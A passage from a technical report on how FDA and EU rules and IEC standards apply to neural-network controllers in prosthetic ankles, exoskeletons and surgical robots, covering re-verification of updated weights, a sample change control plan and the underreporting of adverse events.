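The FDA's main guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued in January 2025, is still a draft. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that it covers risk, data and the user interface over the whole life of a product. The draft recommends how manufacturers should design and maintain a device and what they should include in a marketing submission. FDA guidance is not binding, and an exempt prosthetic ankle needs no marketing submission, so the recommendations about submissions do not apply to it.

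The agency put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the agency has since moved that version to the top tier for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

The FDA issued draft guidance specifically for surgical robots in September 2026. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page document with criteria for system stability, delay, instrument motion and position control. Because these criteria concern the instrument's movement, they are closer to the second safety claim than a general software requirement is. The draft covers robots under a practitioner's direct control or supervision and excludes autonomous ones (Medmarc, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, 2026). A network that smooths a surgeon's hand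 movements could therefore fall within its scope, but one that steers an endoscope by itself would not. The FDA still considers some of the advice relevant to autonomous systems.

The FDA scheduled a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated medical robots for 2 and 3 December 2026. Its announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), describes the event as a way to learn from manufacturers, clinicians and patients, so requirements for such robots probably won't be settled soon. Even the narrower draft is contested. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked for changes to the draft's cybersecurity requirements and for answers on animal testing and simulation.

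### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also sorts devices by risk. Powered devices that no stricter rule covers are in class I. Manufacturers generally put powered leg prostheses in this class, which lets them declare conformity themselves. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device or the manufacturer's quality system. Software that drives a device takes the same class as the device, so using a neural network does not by itself move a prosthetic ankle into a higher class.

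Even a class I device must meet the regulation's general safety requirements. Those requirements include that programmable devices perform repeatably and reliably, and that the manufacturer reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible. For the ankle, one such fault is a frozen thigh sensor. An independent limiter would keep the command in range, but the manufacturer would also need evidence of how the leg behaves after the sensor freezes.

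Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, whether AI in a medical device counts as high-risk depends on the same classes. It does only if the device needs assessment by a notified body, so the high-risk duties would cover a class IIa exoskeleton but not a class I ankle whose manufacturer self-declares conformity. The duties include risk management, data quality, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act does not require a formal proof as evidence of robustness.

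As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted sets their start date at 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply to them directly. Manufacturers planning a launch in 2027 or later will need to check the current consolidated text of both laws.

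### Standards for moving devices

IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, requires an end stop or equivalent to keep a moving part within its range, even after a single fault. A mechanical stop on an exoskeleton joint can meet this requirement whatever the network commands. Clipping the commanded angle is not enough, because the wearer's weight can push the joint past that angle.

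Two further standards from 2019 add requirements for particular robots. IEC 80601-2-78 covers robots that support or exercise a patient's movement, including medical exoskeletons, and IEC 80601-2-77 covers robotically assisted surgical equipment. Both address unwanted motion and excessive force but let the manufacturer set many of the numerical limits through its risk management. IEC 80601-2-78 excludes prosthetic limbs, which ISO 22523 covers. None of these standards requires a proof about a neural network's outputs.

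### When the network is no longer the one that was tested

A proof applies to one set of weights. If a clinic tunes the controller to a new wearer, or the controller keeps learning at home, the proof no longer covers the network on the device. Manufacturers can deal with this in several ways, and can combine them.

Freezing the weights keeps the proof valid, but the wearer still changes. People gain weight, grow stronger and put their sensors on slightly differently each day. In the 13-month study by Nowak and colleagues, a man using a prosthetic hand needed controller updates because some actions became unreliable. With frozen weights, the hand would have worked less well over time.

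Repeating the proof after every update keeps it current. The device runs the old weights until the verifier has passed the new ones, and a timeout counts as a failure. Suppose 2,000 wearers each receive a new network every week, or 104,000 networks a year. At one minute per proof, one computer could check them all in about 72 days. A ten-minute supervised walk with each network would take more than 17,000 hours. It is therefore practical to verify every update but not to test each one on a person, so a human trial would have to test the tuning procedure on a sample of wearers.

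Confining what can change allows one proof to cover every permitted setting. Suppose a verifier has shown that the ankle network's output *y* stays between −10° and 20°, and the clinic can adjust only a gain *g* and an offset *c*:

$$a = 5 + g\,(y-5) + c,\qquad 0.8\le g\le 1.1,\qquad -2\le c\le 2$$

The difference *y* − 5 is at most 15° in either direction. The gain can increase this to 16.5°, and the offset can add 2°, so the command stays between −13.5° and 23.5°, within the limit of −14° to 24°, for every permitted setting. If the network's output changes by at most 1.8° per step, the command changes by at most 1.98°, which also meets the limit of 2° per step. This bound on the change per step holds only while *g* and *c* stay fixed. If the software changed the offset by 0.5° during a stride, the command could change by 2.48° in one step, so the software should make such adjustments when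 the wearer is sitting down.

The same approach can allow some learning inside the network. Let each weight and the constant in the output layer change by at most δ, and let *h* be the outputs of the 32 units that feed it. The command then moves by at most

$$|\Delta y|\le \delta\Big(1+\sum_i h_i\Big)$$

If each unit outputs at most 10 and δ is 0.01, the change is at most 3.21°. The original proof must therefore leave a margin of 3.21° at each end of the ankle's range. Larger personal adjustments need a larger margin, which leaves the original network less of the range.

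The last choice is to rely on a limiter that never changes. It bounds the outputs of every future version of the network, but it can't detect when the network gradually learns to make the prosthesis push off too early while its outputs stay within the permitted range.

A clip can also cause problems if the controller keeps learning while its command is being limited. Suppose the clip limits the ankle to 24°, the target is 26°, and the controller raises its command whenever the ankle falls short. The ankle can't reach the target, so the command keeps rising, perhaps to 40°. If the target later drops to 20°, the ankle stays at 24° until the controller has learned to bring its command back below 24°. Control engineers call a similar problem windup. One remedy is to pause learning while the clip is changing the command.

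### Planning changes in advance

The FDA accepts some planned changes through a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with the original device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan has to describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Changes outside the plan may still need a new submission. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

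The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning. If the provider set out a change in advance and the original assessment covered it, the change does not count as a substantial modification and does not require a new assessment.

A plan for the ankle might look like this. The thresholds are illustrations, not FDA figures:

| Part of the plan | Draft for the ankle controller |
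|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New weights for the same network, fitted to more recordings of level walking by adults with below-knee amputations; a gain of 0.8 to 1.1 and an offset of up to 2° for each wearer |
| Changes outside the plan | Any change to the limits, limiter, sensors or command rate; use on stairs; new groups of wearers |
| Proof | Two verifiers show that the network with its stored weights outputs −10° to 20° over the stated input region, and changes by at most 1.8° per step |
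| Accuracy | On recordings from 30 people left out of training, average error is at most 0.2° above the original version's, and no person's error is more than 1° above it |
| Running code | The device reproduces the verified network's commands to within 0.01° and never takes more than 10 ms |
| Human trial | Ten amputees in harnesses each take 300 strides without a fall or a disturbance they rate as large |
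| Release | 5% of wearers use the new version for four weeks before the rest receive it |
| Return to the old version | The limiter alters more than 1% of commands in any hour of walking, or the log links a fall to a command |

The accuracy test compares each update with the original version to limit the total error that successive updates can add. If each update were instead allowed 0.2° more error than the previous version, twelve monthly updates could add 2.4° without failing a test. The test on individuals matters because average accuracy could stay good even if the network became much worse for one person.

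The human trial can catch only gross errors. Even if all 3,000 strides pass without a failure, the true failure rate could be one in 1,000 strides, far above the rate accepted in the previous section's safety case. The staged release adds evidence if the devices send back their logs and the manufacturer reads them before the other wearers receive the update.

To return to the old version, the device has to restore that version's gain, offset and sensor calibration along with its weights, and switch while the wearer is seated. Switching mid-stride could make the command jump, and the limiter would only spread the jump over several control steps. The wearer may also have adapted to the new version and find the old one unfamiliar. The final guidance of December 2024 added a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024). If the controller is tuned to each wearer, a version number has to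 identify both the shared weights and that wearer's settings.

The manufacturer of a prosthetic ankle that is exempt from notification has no submission to attach the plan to. It could still follow the plan as an internal procedure, but the FDA would not have reviewed the thresholds. An exoskeleton manufacturer could include such a plan in its 510(k).

### Injury reports and what they miss

The largest body of reports concerns surgical robots. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) counted 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. The robot did not necessarily cause the reported deaths. Roughly 900 of the reports (8.6%) involved unintended operation of instruments, which includes uncontrolled movement. These robots followed a surgeon's hand movements, so the figures describe failures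 of conventional control and hardware.

Most evidence for exoskeletons comes from small trials run before clearance. For the Cyberdyne exoskeleton that the FDA cleared in 2017, Innolitics (2017) records mild skin redness from the electrodes and no serious device-related events. A small trial can rule out frequent injuries but not rare ones. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database collects information on each type of device, with links to adverse-event reports and recalls, so an engineer can look there for problems with similar products.

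Many adverse events involving powered prostheses probably go unreported. US manufacturers must report the deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions they learn about, even for exempt devices, and hospitals have reporting duties too. But a wearer who falls at home doesn't have to tell anyone. People with amputations also fall for many other reasons, so the wearer and the clinician may not suspect a badly timed command from the controller. Joint damage that develops over ten years is even less likely to be reported as a controller problem.

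Underreporting also makes a bad update hard to spot. Suppose 2,000 people wear the ankle and the accepted rate is one harmful event per wearer in ten years. That gives 50 events every three months. If one event in 20 leads to a report, the manufacturer expects 2.5 reports per three months. An update that doubled the rate would cause 50 extra harmful events in that period but raise the expected number of reports only to five. Even if the rate had not changed, five or more reports would arrive in about 11% of three-month periods, so five reports would not be clear evidence of a problem.

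Reports also don't show how often a device fails per hour or stride, because they don't include how much people used it. A log on the device can record use. For each fall or sudden stop, it should also keep the last few seconds of sensor readings, the network's outputs, the limiter's commands and the joint's actual angles, together with the software version. An engineer could then tell whether the network generated the movement, the limiter let it through, or the wearer's weight pushed the joint there.
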